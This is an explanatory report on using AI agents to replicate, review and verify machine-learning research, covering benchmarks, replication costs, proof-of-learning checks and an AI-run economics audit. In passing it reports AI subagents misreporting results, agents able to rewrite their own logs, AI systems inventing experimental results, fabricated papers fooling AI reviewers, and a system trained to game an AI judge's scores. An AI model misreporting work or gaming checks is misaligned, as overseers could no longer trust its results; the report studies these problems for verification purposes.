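The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments, repairing broken software environments, and writing code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and logs and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments behind the final papers. Subagents, to which the main agents delegated work, misreported results five times, but the main agents caught every case before the final draft. The human graders still gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

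The lower-scoring paper shows why. It was about how to build a detector that warns when a prediction model's incoming data no longer resemble its training data. The agent tested several signals from inside the model, mostly on artificially altered data. None worked well, so the agent concluded that no such signal could be useful. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Re-running the experiments would confirm that the tested signals failed, but it wouldn't show that every other signal must fail.

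The other project studied the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. Its grader, David Africa, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the personality traits it studied and that one of its measures might be circular. Repeating the experiments with the same traits and the same measure would test neither objection.

AI reviewers had noticed many of these faults. Each agent could send its draft to a subagent that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer objected that failure on "six hand-designed statistics" didn't settle the question about signals, and it criticised the hand-picked traits. Across fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance. But it listed the fatal objections alongside minor ones, and the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims rather than redesigning the experiments, as they needed to.

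Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports a similar weakness in AI agents across 619 laboratory-reasoning tasks. The agents used contradictory evidence to change their answers only 26% of the time, and they made claims without supporting evidence in 53% of the tasks.

The agents in CRUX did correct one serious fault themselves. In the persona project, after a bad review, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. Agents can therefore compare methods fairly, at least when a reviewer pushes them to run stronger experiments.

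Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less open to a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures, although Sol found a real dataset, while Opus had relied mostly on artificial changes.

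The study also can't show how good the AI reviewer was. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Testing the AI reviewer properly would require good papers too.

### What human reviewers catch

The graders in CRUX had spent months on the questions the agents tried to answer. Most reviewers know less about a paper's subject and have only a few hours to read it.

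*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI research systems received summaries of eight award-winning ICML papers and wrote their own papers on the same subjects. Three AI reviewers rejected 27 of the 37 manuscripts they assessed, and three people reviewed each of the other ten. Of these human reviews, 59% reported fabricated or unsupported claims. The human reviewers' average ratings were in the reject or borderline-reject range for every system.

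The human and AI reviewers agreed more about soundness than these verdicts suggest. Their soundness scores for the ten papers had a correlation of 0.77, but the correlation of their overall ratings was only 0.29, too weak to distinguish from chance in such a small sample. The AI reviewers could apparently rank the papers by soundness, but they accepted papers too readily. Human reviewers never saw the 27 rejected papers, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers also rejected better work.

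*MLReplicate* had people evaluate papers written by AI systems, including CycleResearcher, which runs no experiments, so any new experimental results in its papers must be invented. Reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their evaluations of its papers, the lowest rate for any system. Some of these papers may have contained no experiments, because two of the eight original papers argue for a policy. If the papers did report experiments, reviewers failed to notice in most evaluations that nobody had run them, even though they knew that an AI had written every paper. An agent trying to re-run the work would have discovered immediately that there was no code.

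Reviewers also miss most errors that researchers plant in manuscripts to test them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which reviewers found between a quarter and a third of these errors, and training made little difference. The missed errors were in the text, so reviewers could have found them without running code.

A paper usually has several reviewers, but like replicators, they tend to miss the same hard errors. If each reviewer catches 30% of errors and all errors are equally hard to spot, three reviewers will catch 66% together. If each reviewer has a 55% chance of catching each error in the easier half and a 5% chance for each in the harder half, the average is still 30%, but three reviewers will catch only 53%.

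Human verdicts are also inconsistent. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. These figures are consistent, because if each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and only about 12 are accepted by both, the committees disagree on about 25. Acceptance by one committee is therefore weak evidence of quality, though the disagreement doesn't measure how many errors reviewers miss, since some of it must concern taste or importance.

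Reviewers seldom re-run anything and are not generally expected to. NeurIPS asks them to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line. Repeating the experiments by hand can take days, far longer than a review.

AI now does some of the reviewing. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. AI reviewers can be easy to deceive. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes an experiment called BadScientist, in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers under the most successful strategy tested.

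### Comparing people with agents

The AI Replication Games, run by Brodeur and colleagues (2025), compared people and AI more directly by having human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams reproduce social-science studies and look for errors. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) cites the shortcomings of the AI-led teams and tries to solve them by having the AI run the analysis and work from the output.

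Agents have since become much better at reproducing results, as Claude Code's scores on the tasks set by Alizadeh and colleagues show. But those tasks didn't test the other half of the teams' job, which was finding errors in published work.

Other evidence suggests that agents are good at finding errors that show up in a program's output, such as crashes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that automated verifiers caught nearly all planted execution failures when they had the logs, but fewer mismatches between a paper and its code. Their detection rate for execution failures isn't directly comparable with the quarter to a third of errors that human reviewers catch, because the two groups were looking for different errors, and some errors, such as a flawed comparison, don't show up in logs.

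*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment that supports the same conclusion. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote studies, shared their code and data, and reviewed one another's work. They linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files that produced them. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Maier concludes that agents are reliable checkers when they run the code. Most of the studies involved fairly small language models, so the agents could usually run the code, which often isn't possible for larger experiments.

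People still seem better at deciding which faults are fatal. The AI reviewers in CRUX noticed many of the same problems as the human experts but gave them too little weight, and the AI reviewers in *MLReplicate* accepted papers that people rejected. But this advantage may depend on expertise and time that few papers receive. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of CRUX by its leaders, reports that the team spent more than a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs, which is more time than any conference could give to each of thousands of submissions.

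For most papers, an agent that re-runs the code would add a check that nobody currently makes. It would catch a paper whose experiments never took place, which a human reviewer might well miss. But it would report a successful reproduction of the lung-scan study at 90%, and a reviewer would still need to ask how the researchers had divided the patients.

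## The cost of re-running large experiments

Most machine-learning experiments are cheap to repeat, but training a frontier model (one of the largest and most capable) again could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In both cases, the cost includes the agent's tokens (the units of text that developers charge for), the experiment's computing, the grading, and the time of any people involved.

### What a small replication costs

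The four agents in *RECLAIM* made 396 attempts to reproduce results, none of which should have needed more than 96 H100-hours. Salunkhe and colleagues put the total cost at $4,835, or $12.21 per attempt. Since 73 attempts succeeded, each confirmed reproduction cost an average of $66. Computing, priced at $2 per H100-hour, made up 78% of the total, and tokens the rest.

| Agent | Tokens per attempt | Computing per attempt | Total per attempt | Total per confirmed reproduction |
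|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $0.15 | $13.51 | $13.66 | $50 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $2.39 | $8.06 | $10.45 | $80 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | $0.83 | $5.34 | $6.17 | $61 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | $7.32 | $11.24 | $18.56 | $80 |

Token costs can depend heavily on the model. In *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), agents re-ran the code of 36 machine-learning papers and tried to reproduce an average of 29 results from each. Claude Opus 5 used about $97 of tokens per paper and reproduced 89% of the results, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash used $11 and reproduced 68%. These costs exclude GPU time. Each agent could use eight H100s for up to 24 hours per paper, which would add as much as $384 at $2 per H100-hour.

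Wang and colleagues also had Opus 5 prepare a package for each paper, with repaired code, installation instructions and a guide. With these packages, the average success rate of four models rose from 76% to 93%, and their token costs fell by about a fifth. But each package cost $140 to build. Three of the models would have to replicate all 36 papers 8 to 13 times before the savings covered that cost, and Gemini would have to do so about 76 times because its tokens were so cheap. Most papers will never be re-run that often, so the better reason to build the packages is that they make replication more reliable.

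The $12.21 figure in *RECLAIM* excludes grading, which can cost more than the attempt itself. PaperBench's LLM judge, for example, cost about $66 per attempt.

The cost estimate also leaves out human time. Paying someone $60 an hour to spend half an hour reading the logs of each attempt would add $30 per attempt, or about $163 per confirmed reproduction, which would then be most of the total cost.

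Agents do seem to save people a lot of time, but the evidence is thin:

- *AI Copilots for Reproducibility in Science* (2025) reports that a paper which had taken a researcher 33 hours to reproduce took about one hour with an AI system. This was a single paper, chosen because someone had already reproduced it.
- *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) estimates that AI reduced human effort by a factor of four to six, for about $34 in model use. The comparison relies on the researchers' memory of how long similar work used to take.
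- *RepLLM* (2025) reports that people spent 23 to 93 minutes repairing the code that an AI system wrote for each of seven computer-networking papers. Most of the repairs supplied details that the papers had left out.

### What repeating a frontier run would cost

The following arithmetic gives a rough cost for repeating the training of a frontier model. Suppose that the training takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations and that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second:

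5 × 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² seconds, or about 350 million H100-hours

350 million H100-hours × $2 = $700 million

The price per hour comes from Salunkhe and colleagues. The other two inputs are assumptions, not measurements of a particular model. The assumed speed is about 40% of the H100's advertised peak for 16-bit arithmetic, because processors spend part of their time waiting for data. The cost is proportional to the size of the run, so a run one-tenth as large would cost $70 million.

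The estimate leaves out staff, data, storage, failed runs, and the agent's own tokens. It also covers only one run. Testing whether a new training method beats an old one would take at least two runs, and five runs with different random seeds would cost $3.5 billion. However, newer processors may do the same work for less, and a company that owns its processors may pay less than the rental price.

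Time and hardware are obstacles as well as money. A single repeat would take almost five months on 100,000 H100s. Other frontier developers are the organisations most able to supply that much hardware, but they would have to delay their own work to do it.

Few published experiments are anywhere near as large as those behind the most capable models. Salunkhe and colleagues estimated the computing needed for the smallest experiment that would support the main claim of each of 620 NeurIPS papers. The median was about four H100-hours, or $8. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 papers and excluded only four for needing too much computing. Cost therefore rules out re-running only a small share of papers, but that share includes the experiments behind the most capable models.

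### Why unspent computing doesn't settle the matter

In *RECLAIM*, the agents used only 18.5% of the computing they were allowed, partly because the organisers rounded each paper's allowance up to 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours. This made the total more than twice what the organisers thought the experiments needed. But the agents used only about 41% of even the estimated need, and Salunkhe and colleagues conclude that a lack of computing did not limit them. The agents' main limitation in these small experiments was a lack of skill.

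That conclusion depends on giving agents enough computing power. Salunkhe and colleagues contrast their test with NatureBench, which allows four hours per task and attributes 24.4% of failed runs to a lack of time or budget.

Better agents may also need more computing, because they get far enough to run the full experiment. The four agents in *RECLAIM* rank in the same order by confirmed reproductions and by computing used, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash highest on both and MiniMax-M2.7 lowest.

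An agent's skill at replicating a frontier run would matter only if someone had already paid for the computing. Agents often succeed on small experiments by running them, finding a mistake and trying again. Hans and Bilionis's agent needed 71 executions for one of its replications. Nobody could work that way at $700 million per attempt. A more skilful agent would need fewer attempts, but each would still cost as much.

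### Smaller experiments and released weights

The simplest substitute for a large experiment is a smaller one that tests the same claim. The replicator lists the paper's model sizes and datasets, picks the cheapest combination that still supports the main claim, and uses the published result for that combination as the target. For SharpZO, this is the test on EuroSAT, which Salunkhe and colleagues estimate needs 0.07 H100-hours, or about 14 cents of computing.

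Re-running a paper's smaller experiments and getting matching results shows that the method works at the size tested. It can't show that the method still works in a much larger model. For example, the method that Anthropic's agents found for supervising stronger models didn't transfer cleanly to production scale. Smaller experiments also can't test a claim that an ability appears only above a certain size, and this approach isn't available if the paper reports only one very large experiment.

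If the authors have released the trained model's weights, the replicator can skip the training, run the model on the test data and compare the score with the published one. Of the 1,029 results that Wang and colleagues asked agents to reproduce, 398 needed only this kind of evaluation.

Evaluation costs little because a test contains far less text than the training data. Suppose a model was trained on 20 trillion tokens and the test has 10 million. Reading a token takes about a third as much computing as training on it, so if training cost $700 million, the test would cost a little over $100. Even if writing long answers made the test a thousand times more expensive, it would still cost far less than training.

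Re-running the evaluation confirms that the model gets the published score, but doesn't show how the model was trained. The developer may have trained it on different data from the data described in the paper, or on the test questions. Wang and colleagues therefore don't accept an evaluation as proof that someone completed the training. Developers also keep the weights of many frontier models private. An outsider can test such a model through the developer's paid service, but has to trust that it is the model described in the paper.

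### Repeating parts of the training

A checker can test the training itself without repeating all of it. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, and developers usually save the weights from time to time. These saved versions, called checkpoints, let someone else start in the middle. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this into a formal procedure, mainly to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to check work done by outside contractors:

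1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records the settings and the examples used at each step. It also records a hash of the examples, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them.
2. The checker confirms that the first checkpoint contains random weights, as a new model should. If training began from an existing model, that model needs a record of its own.
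3. The checker chooses some segments between checkpoints, loads the weights from the start of each one, and repeats its training steps on the recorded examples.
4. The checker compares the new weights with the next checkpoint and rejects the record if they differ by more than a set tolerance.

A successful check shows that the recorded data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next. The developer can't easily invent such a record afterward, because each checkpoint has to follow from the one before it. But the check doesn't show whether the experiment was well designed, or whether the developer trained ten models and reported only the best.

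The cost depends on how much of the training the checker repeats. If the training has 1,000 segments and the developer invented 100 of them, a checker who repeats 22 at random has about a 90% chance (1 − 0.9²²) of picking at least one invented segment. Repeating 22 segments of the $700 million run would cost about $15 million. If the developer invented only one segment, the same check would have about a 2% chance of finding it. Random checks are therefore much more likely to catch widespread fabrication than a brief change.

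Shorter segments take less computation to check, but the developer has to store more checkpoints. Jia and colleagues trained networks in 200 passes through a set of images. With one checkpoint per pass, checking a segment from every pass would mean repeating the whole training. With ten per pass, the same number of checks would repeat only 10% of it, but the checkpoints would take up ten times as much space.

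Jia and colleagues recommend checking the segments in which the weights changed most, because they expect forged records to contain large jumps. A forger who knows this rule can try to spread the changes out. Choosing segments at random, after the developer has handed over the record, would be harder to prepare for. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes that no method of choosing a subset is formally guaranteed to be secure.

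Repeating only some segments can also help keep training data confidential. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes an earlier scheme in which the developer publishes hashes of all the training data but reveals only the examples the checker needs.

### How a false record can pass

Researchers have since found ways to forge these records. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) points out that checks become less accurate as the checker uses less computing. The tolerance is another weakness, because a forged segment only has to end close to the next checkpoint. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a developer can replace some training examples in the record with others that change the weights in almost the same way, so the record passes even though it misstates the data.

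Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose checking the data more directly. The developer commits to a random seed before training, so it can't later pick one that suits a false record. Models temporarily fit recent training examples unusually well, so the record is suspect if a checkpoint does no better on the examples it supposedly just trained on than on similar ones. The checker has to run the model on the examples but doesn't have to retrain it.

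Choi and colleagues report that their procedures caught every attack then known from research on proof-of-learning, but this result doesn't cover attacks that nobody had thought of yet. Showing that the developer used the listed data is also easier than showing that it used nothing else. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), researchers had yet to make proof-of-learning practical for very large models or resistant to deliberate forgery.

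### Why identical code can give different results

The checker needs a tolerance because the same program can give different results on different processors, even with the same random seed. Computers round numbers after each calculation, so the order of the calculations can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

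Graphics processors such as the H100 split long sums into parts and compute them in parallel. Different models of processor split the sums differently, so they round at different points. Each rounding difference is tiny, but every training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the differences grow.

Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier twice with the same starting weights, settings and order of examples. The two sets of final weights were about 96% as far apart as those of two models trained independently from different starting points. When they repeated single steps from saved checkpoints, the difference was only about 0.1% of the distance between the independently trained models. Repeating short segments therefore allows a much closer comparison of the weights than repeating the whole run, and it takes less compute.

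Two models with different weights can have nearly the same accuracy, so most replications only need to match the original score within a tolerance. Exact agreement matters when a checker wants to rule out small forgeries, because any difference is then a sign that someone ran a different program.

The standard settings for making results repeatable may not be enough. Jia and colleagues found that these settings reduced the distance for the small classifier from 96% to 57%, but lowered its accuracy by more than one percentage point. The settings made no clear difference for a larger network.

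Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, achieved exact agreement by making every processor add numbers in the same order. Most of the team works at Gensyn, a company that develops this technology. Their software, RepOps, still does calculations at the same time when their order doesn't affect the result. The table shows how much longer programs took with RepOps than with ordinary code:

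| Model | Nvidia processor | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100 (40 GB) | 84% | 312% |
| Llama (1 billion parameters) | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama (1 billion parameters) | A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama (8 billion parameters) | A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

If RepOps's lowest training overhead, 67%, applied to a frontier run, exact repeatability would raise the cost from $700 million to about $1.2 billion. But RepOps works on only one processor at a time, while a frontier run combines results from many thousands. It also uses 32-bit numbers, while developers often train with 16-bit numbers to save time and memory, so the added cost over normal practice would be higher.

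*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the developer calculates with extra digits, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded when the choice was close. A checker who retrains the model using this record gets identical weights. This worked on three types of Nvidia processor for models with up to 117 million parameters. According to Arun and colleagues, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed 18 megabytes of rounding records for every step. The developer has to save these records during training, so the method can't be used to check a model that was trained without them.

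### Settling a disagreement between two runs

Exact repeatability makes it possible to settle a dispute about a long training run with very little computing. In refereed delegation, a client asks two or more companies to run the same program. If their answers match, the client accepts the result. If not, a referee finds out who is wrong. Arun and colleagues adapted the idea to training:

1. Both companies send the referee hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that differs.
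2. The companies repeat only the segment before that point, saving checkpoints more often, until they have narrowed the disagreement to one training step.
3. They send hashes for each operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication, and the referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
4. The referee checks that both used the right operation and inputs, and repeats that one operation if necessary.

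With 20 checkpoints at each stage, each company has to repeat less than 6% of the training to settle the dispute. The referee does far less work and doesn't need a machine that could train the model.

The client gets the right answer if at least one company ran the program honestly. If every company cheats or suffers the same fault, the referee may accept a wrong answer. Arun and colleagues therefore recommend using companies that are unlikely to collude or to depend on the same data centre.

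In refereed delegation, the referee does little computation, but at least two companies still have to run the whole program. For the frontier example, those runs would cost at least $1.4 billion, not including the cost of exact repeatability. Using the method only on a single segment of training that a developer and a checker disagree about would cost less.

With a cryptographic proof, the developer could show that it ran the program correctly without a second run. But Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the program itself. For the frontier example, that would cost $7 trillion.

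### Checking training logs

Checking the logs of a training run costs much less than repeating the run. A checker compares the settings in the log with those in the paper, confirms that the published score appears in the program's output, and looks for gaps, restarts and runs that the paper doesn't mention.

Simple arithmetic can also expose an impossible claim. If a log showed that 100,000 H100s had completed the frontier run in ten days, each would have needed to run more than 14 times as fast as in the estimate above, so the number of operations, the hardware or the dates would have to be wrong.

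Logs can reveal substitutions that a score doesn't show. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to measure how long one pass through the training data took. It measured 32.5 seconds but reported an estimate of 206 seconds for the full dataset. Both values fell within the tolerance, so only the logs showed that the reported time was an estimate.

The same study gives some idea of how often an AI auditor catches such problems. Two people checked 818 of the agents' results and found 39 invalid. OpenAI's Codex had caught 31 of these and Claude 24, and each had wrongly flagged only four of the 779 valid results. This is good performance for a cheap check, but the auditors were reading agents' records of fairly small experiments. A developer's logs of a run lasting several months may be much harder to follow.

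A log is also only as trustworthy as whoever controls it. In *RECLAIM*, the agents could rewrite their own command logs, and Salunkhe and colleagues had no automatic way to detect this, so they told the judge to treat the logs as unverified claims. Publishing a hash of the log every day during training would make later changes detectable. A developer could still record false information, though, so a checker would still need to repeat some of the training.

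### Extrapolating from small runs

A checker can also train several small models and use the trend in their results to predict how a large one would perform. For example, training the same kind of model with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations would cost about $15,000 in total at the prices used above. The checker then fits a curve to the models' errors, extends it to the size of the original run, and compares the prediction with the published result.

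The usual curve has the form:

L(C) = E + aC⁻ᵇ

Here L is the model's error, C is the amount of computing, and E is the error that would remain no matter how much computing the developer used. The constants a and b describe how large the avoidable error is and how quickly it falls as computing increases.

A small mistake in the scaling exponent b can change the conclusion. Suppose a new training method has 3% less avoidable error than the old one at 10²² operations, and the frontier run is 50,000 times larger. If b is 0.050 for the old method but 0.047 for the new one, the new method's advantage disappears at the frontier scale. Three small runs probably couldn't measure b accurately enough to detect this difference.

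Extrapolation from smaller runs is better at catching a large exaggeration than at confirming a small improvement. If the published result lies far from the extrapolated curve, the checker has a reason to ask for logs and checkpoints. But a result on the curve doesn't prove that the large run took place, since the developer could have calculated the same prediction.

### Experiments outside the computer

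Physical experiments have costs that cheaper computing doesn't reduce. A laboratory still has to buy materials, maintain instruments and pay people to handle samples. Repeating a one-season crop trial also takes another season. An agent can reanalyse the original data for a few dollars, but that won't establish whether a second experiment would produce the same data.

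## Proposals for routine re-running of AI-generated results

Most published machine-learning experiments are cheap to repeat, so conferences, laboratories and funders could have agents re-run them routinely. AI-generated results may need this most, because they can reach readers quickly and without any outside check. In *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (2026), the economist Jason Furman discusses Paperwright, a system he built. One morning in November 2026, he typed a sentence asking how a rise in the UK's minimum wage had affected jobs, incomes and poverty, and three hours later he had a 90-page paper.

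Paperwright chooses the question, finds the data, runs the analysis, writes the paper and sends it to its own referees. At three hours per paper, one copy could write nearly 3,000 papers a year. The referees are part of the same system as the author, so they may miss the same mistakes. Furman has posted five of the papers for others to judge, but nobody could judge thousands by hand.

### Re-running as a condition of publication

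Liu and colleagues have a detailed plan for making re-running part of peer review. Authors would submit an executable package, which would go through three levels of checks:

1. A program confirms that the package is complete and that every claim links to an experiment in it. This takes seconds.
2. An agent reads the package without running anything and scores the argument on six points, such as whether the evidence bears on the claims. This takes minutes.
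3. An agent runs small experiments to test the most important claims, without seeing the published numbers. This takes hours or days.

The conference sets a computing budget for the third level, and the agent marks any claim it can't test within that budget as unverified. Finally, human reviewers receive the reports from the earlier checks and judge whether the work is new and important. The package also gets a signed certificate listing the outcome for each claim, which other agents can consult before they spend computing time building on the work.

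Liu and colleagues say that automated checks should inform human reviewers, not replace them. But under their plan, a paper whose claims still look clearly unsupported after the second level never reaches a human reviewer. An agent would therefore make the final judgment on the design of some studies. The AI reviewers in the CRUX project noticed many of the faults they should have but misjudged how much they mattered, so a person should probably confirm these rejections.

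The third level tests only whether the result goes in the claimed direction, for instance whether a new method beats an old one. A method with no real advantage will still come out ahead about half the time, however often the agent runs it, so the check also needs a minimum margin.

### Logs, second models and standing services

The logs that Luo and colleagues want journals to require would consist largely of failures if they covered every attempt. Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 attempts by AI agents at research-engineering tasks, and failed runs accounted for 90% of the money spent. Few people would read such a log in full, so an agent would have to pick out the parts that matter.

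In the plan by Liu and colleagues, reviewers also learn whether a package records any dead ends, because a history without them suggests that the authors tidied it up. An author who knows this can invent some, unless someone else stores the logs during the work.

A laboratory could also refuse to build on an AI-generated result until a model from a different developer had replicated it. This would focus checking on the most important results, whose mistakes would carry over into later experiments. The main obstacle is secrecy, because the laboratory would have to show unpublished work to a competitor's model or run an openly available model, which might be less capable, on its own machines. Using a different developer's model also only slightly reduces the errors that the original and replicating models share.

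Another idea is to let readers re-run results themselves. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen is imagining that AI will kill the research papers* (2026) quotes a post in which Cowen, an economist, imagines papers with buttons at the end. One would update the paper with the latest data, and another would repeat the analysis in five other plausible ways. The second button would quickly show when a result depends on one debatable choice. But Cowen expects that such papers would have no definitive version. Replicators would then have no fixed version to check unless authors froze one.

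A standing replication service would check papers continuously, whether or not a journal asked it to. Brodeur and 375 co-authors (2026) did similar work on a large scale in *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research*, where they reproduced the analyses of 110 articles from leading journals and tested their robustness. That is more than three authors per article, so a permanent service would probably need AI agents to do much of the work.

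Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues see some value in automated replication where cost or scale rules out human review, because AI working alone reproduced 37% of results in their study. However, they found that people working with AI detected fewer major errors. Staff at a replication service might likewise stop looking for problems once an agent reported a match.

The designs in this table give the main decisions to different people. Liu and colleagues specify most of the first row, and the other two rows show the simplest arrangement of each design.

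| Design | Who picks the results | Who runs them | Who pays | Who decides after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before publication | An agent, guided partly by the authors | The conference's agent | The conference | Human reviewers |
| Second model before use | The laboratory that wants to use the result | The same laboratory | The same laboratory | The same laboratory |
| Standing service | Chance, or a mixture of chance and importance | The service's agents and staff | Funders, or conferences jointly | A panel independent of the authors and the service |

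A laboratory that plans to use a result has good reason to investigate a mismatch properly, because it will waste money if it gets the answer wrong. But it has little reason to publish what it finds, so other laboratories may repeat the same failed replication. A standing service could publish every verdict, but it would need someone willing to pay for checks that mainly benefit other people.

### What random checks can catch

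A service that can't re-run everything could choose results at random. Suppose that 5% of an AI system's results are wrong and that a re-run exposes 60% of the wrong ones. Each re-run then has a 3% chance of exposing a wrong result (0.05 × 0.60), and the chance that 50 re-runs expose at least one is:

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 78%

| Random re-runs | Chance of exposing at least one wrong result | Average number exposed |
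|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.3 |
| 25 | 53% | 0.75 |
| 50 | 78% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 95% | 3 |

Re-running a sample of a system's results is a good way to discover that the system makes mistakes but a poor way to remove them. If 50 of the system's 1,000 results are wrong, 50 re-runs will expose only one or two of them. Even if none of the 50 re-runs exposes a mistake, almost 10% of the system's results could still be wrong, at 95% confidence.

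Random checks are most useful when one producer is responsible for many results. If a service checks 5% of all results, an author with ten of them has a 60% chance of never being checked. An AI system with thousands of results will have many of them checked, and its mistakes are likely to recur because every copy uses the same model. When the service finds a mistake, it can search the system's other results for the same fault, which may be far more useful than correcting one result.

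The replicator would catch fewer than 60% of wrong results if it tended to miss the same kinds of errors as the system. If it caught only 30%, the chance of finding at least one wrong result in 50 re-runs would fall from 78% to 53%, and the service would need 100 re-runs to bring it back to 78%.

Some sound results will also fail their re-runs. If 20% of them do, 50 re-runs will produce nine or ten false alarms along with the one or two real mistakes, and someone will have to tell them apart. The failure rate may be higher than 20%, given how often the agents in *RECLAIM* failed.

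### Paying the replicators

Paying replicators per verdict rewards careless work. At $100 per verdict, for example, a replicator could earn $1,000 a day from ten shallow checks with a 20% error rate, or $100 a day from one thorough check with a 2% error rate.

The service could re-check some verdicts and fine the replicator for the wrong ones. For thorough work to pay as well as shallow work, the fine would have to be about $900 if the service re-checked half of all verdicts, or about $4,500 if it re-checked one in ten. Few replicators would accept those terms, so paying for their time would probably be better.

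Unlike the ICML 2026 challenge, a service should reward an inconclusive verdict as much as any other, provided the replicator documents what went wrong. It should also mix in papers whose results people have already confirmed or refuted, without telling the replicators which ones. This would measure how often each replicator accepts a false claim.

### Authors who write for the checker

Authors will also learn what the checker looks for. In the plan by Liu and colleagues, the agent chooses which claims to test based on the list of contributions, the links between claims, and any claims the authors have flagged. The authors write all three, so they could steer the agent away from a doubtful result by leaving it off the list and linking few other claims to it.

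Some of this adaptation would be welcome, since authors might state their claims more narrowly or say in advance what evidence would refute them. The greater danger is that a developer trains a paper-writing system to get high scores from the checker, much as Faraday's makers trained it on an LLM judge's scores. The system might then learn to write packages that pass whether or not the research is sound. Picking some of the claims to check at random, after submission, would make this harder, as would using several checkers and not telling authors which one will examine their work.

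### An audit published without its code

A large automated audit run outside any of these arrangements led to a dispute in economics in October 2026. An anonymous website, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, listed problems in 138 papers by one or both of these economists, who work at the University of California, Berkeley. They have used their influential estimates of the richest Americans' income and wealth to argue for higher taxes on the rich.

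Californians were about to vote on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) discloses that Saez had given unpaid advice on the proposal's design, which gave him a stake in it.

According to the website, two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, audited each paper separately. They recalculated its main numbers from the authors' files, checked its sources and questioned its assumptions. A third agent then tried to refute each reported problem, discarded those it refuted, looked for others and graded the rest. The final list had 2,035 problems, and 147 were serious enough to change one of a paper's main numbers.

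Cowen (2026) publicised the audit on 28 October in a blog post with the same title as the website, thanking an anonymous reader for the work and calling for a "radical revaluation" of the research and the policy arguments based on it. Pielke, who has studied hurricane damage and writes about quality control in science, reports that Elon Musk then amplified the post. Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job" and pointed out that it had appeared six days before the vote.

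*Proposición 40*, a column in El Espectador, gives more of Zucman's reply. He said that many of the "errors" were choices of method, that other economists had discussed his papers, and that later research had improved on them. Furman also used AI to examine the audit and argued that the audit was biased. However, the column is a second-hand account and wrongly says Cowen ran the audit himself.

Voters rejected the tax by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Billionaires had spent $378 million to defeat it, so it would be very hard to tell whether the audit made any difference.

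The audit partly supports Zucman's point about choices of method. Pielke reports that it classed only 53 of the 147 serious problems as defects and the other 94 as contested choices. The audit also concluded that the main results generally keep their direction but often change in size. The website's title is therefore misleading in calling all 2,035 problems "errors".

Two of its examples show the difference. Tippet and Zucman estimate that a minimum tax on Britain's richest households would raise £10 billion a year. The tax would top up what a household already pays to 2% of its wealth, and they assume that these households now pay 0.2%. According to the audit, the study they cite gives a rate of 1.2% for fortunes between £100 million and £1 billion, which would reduce the estimated revenue to about £8 billion. Anyone can check the 1.2% figure by reading the cited study.

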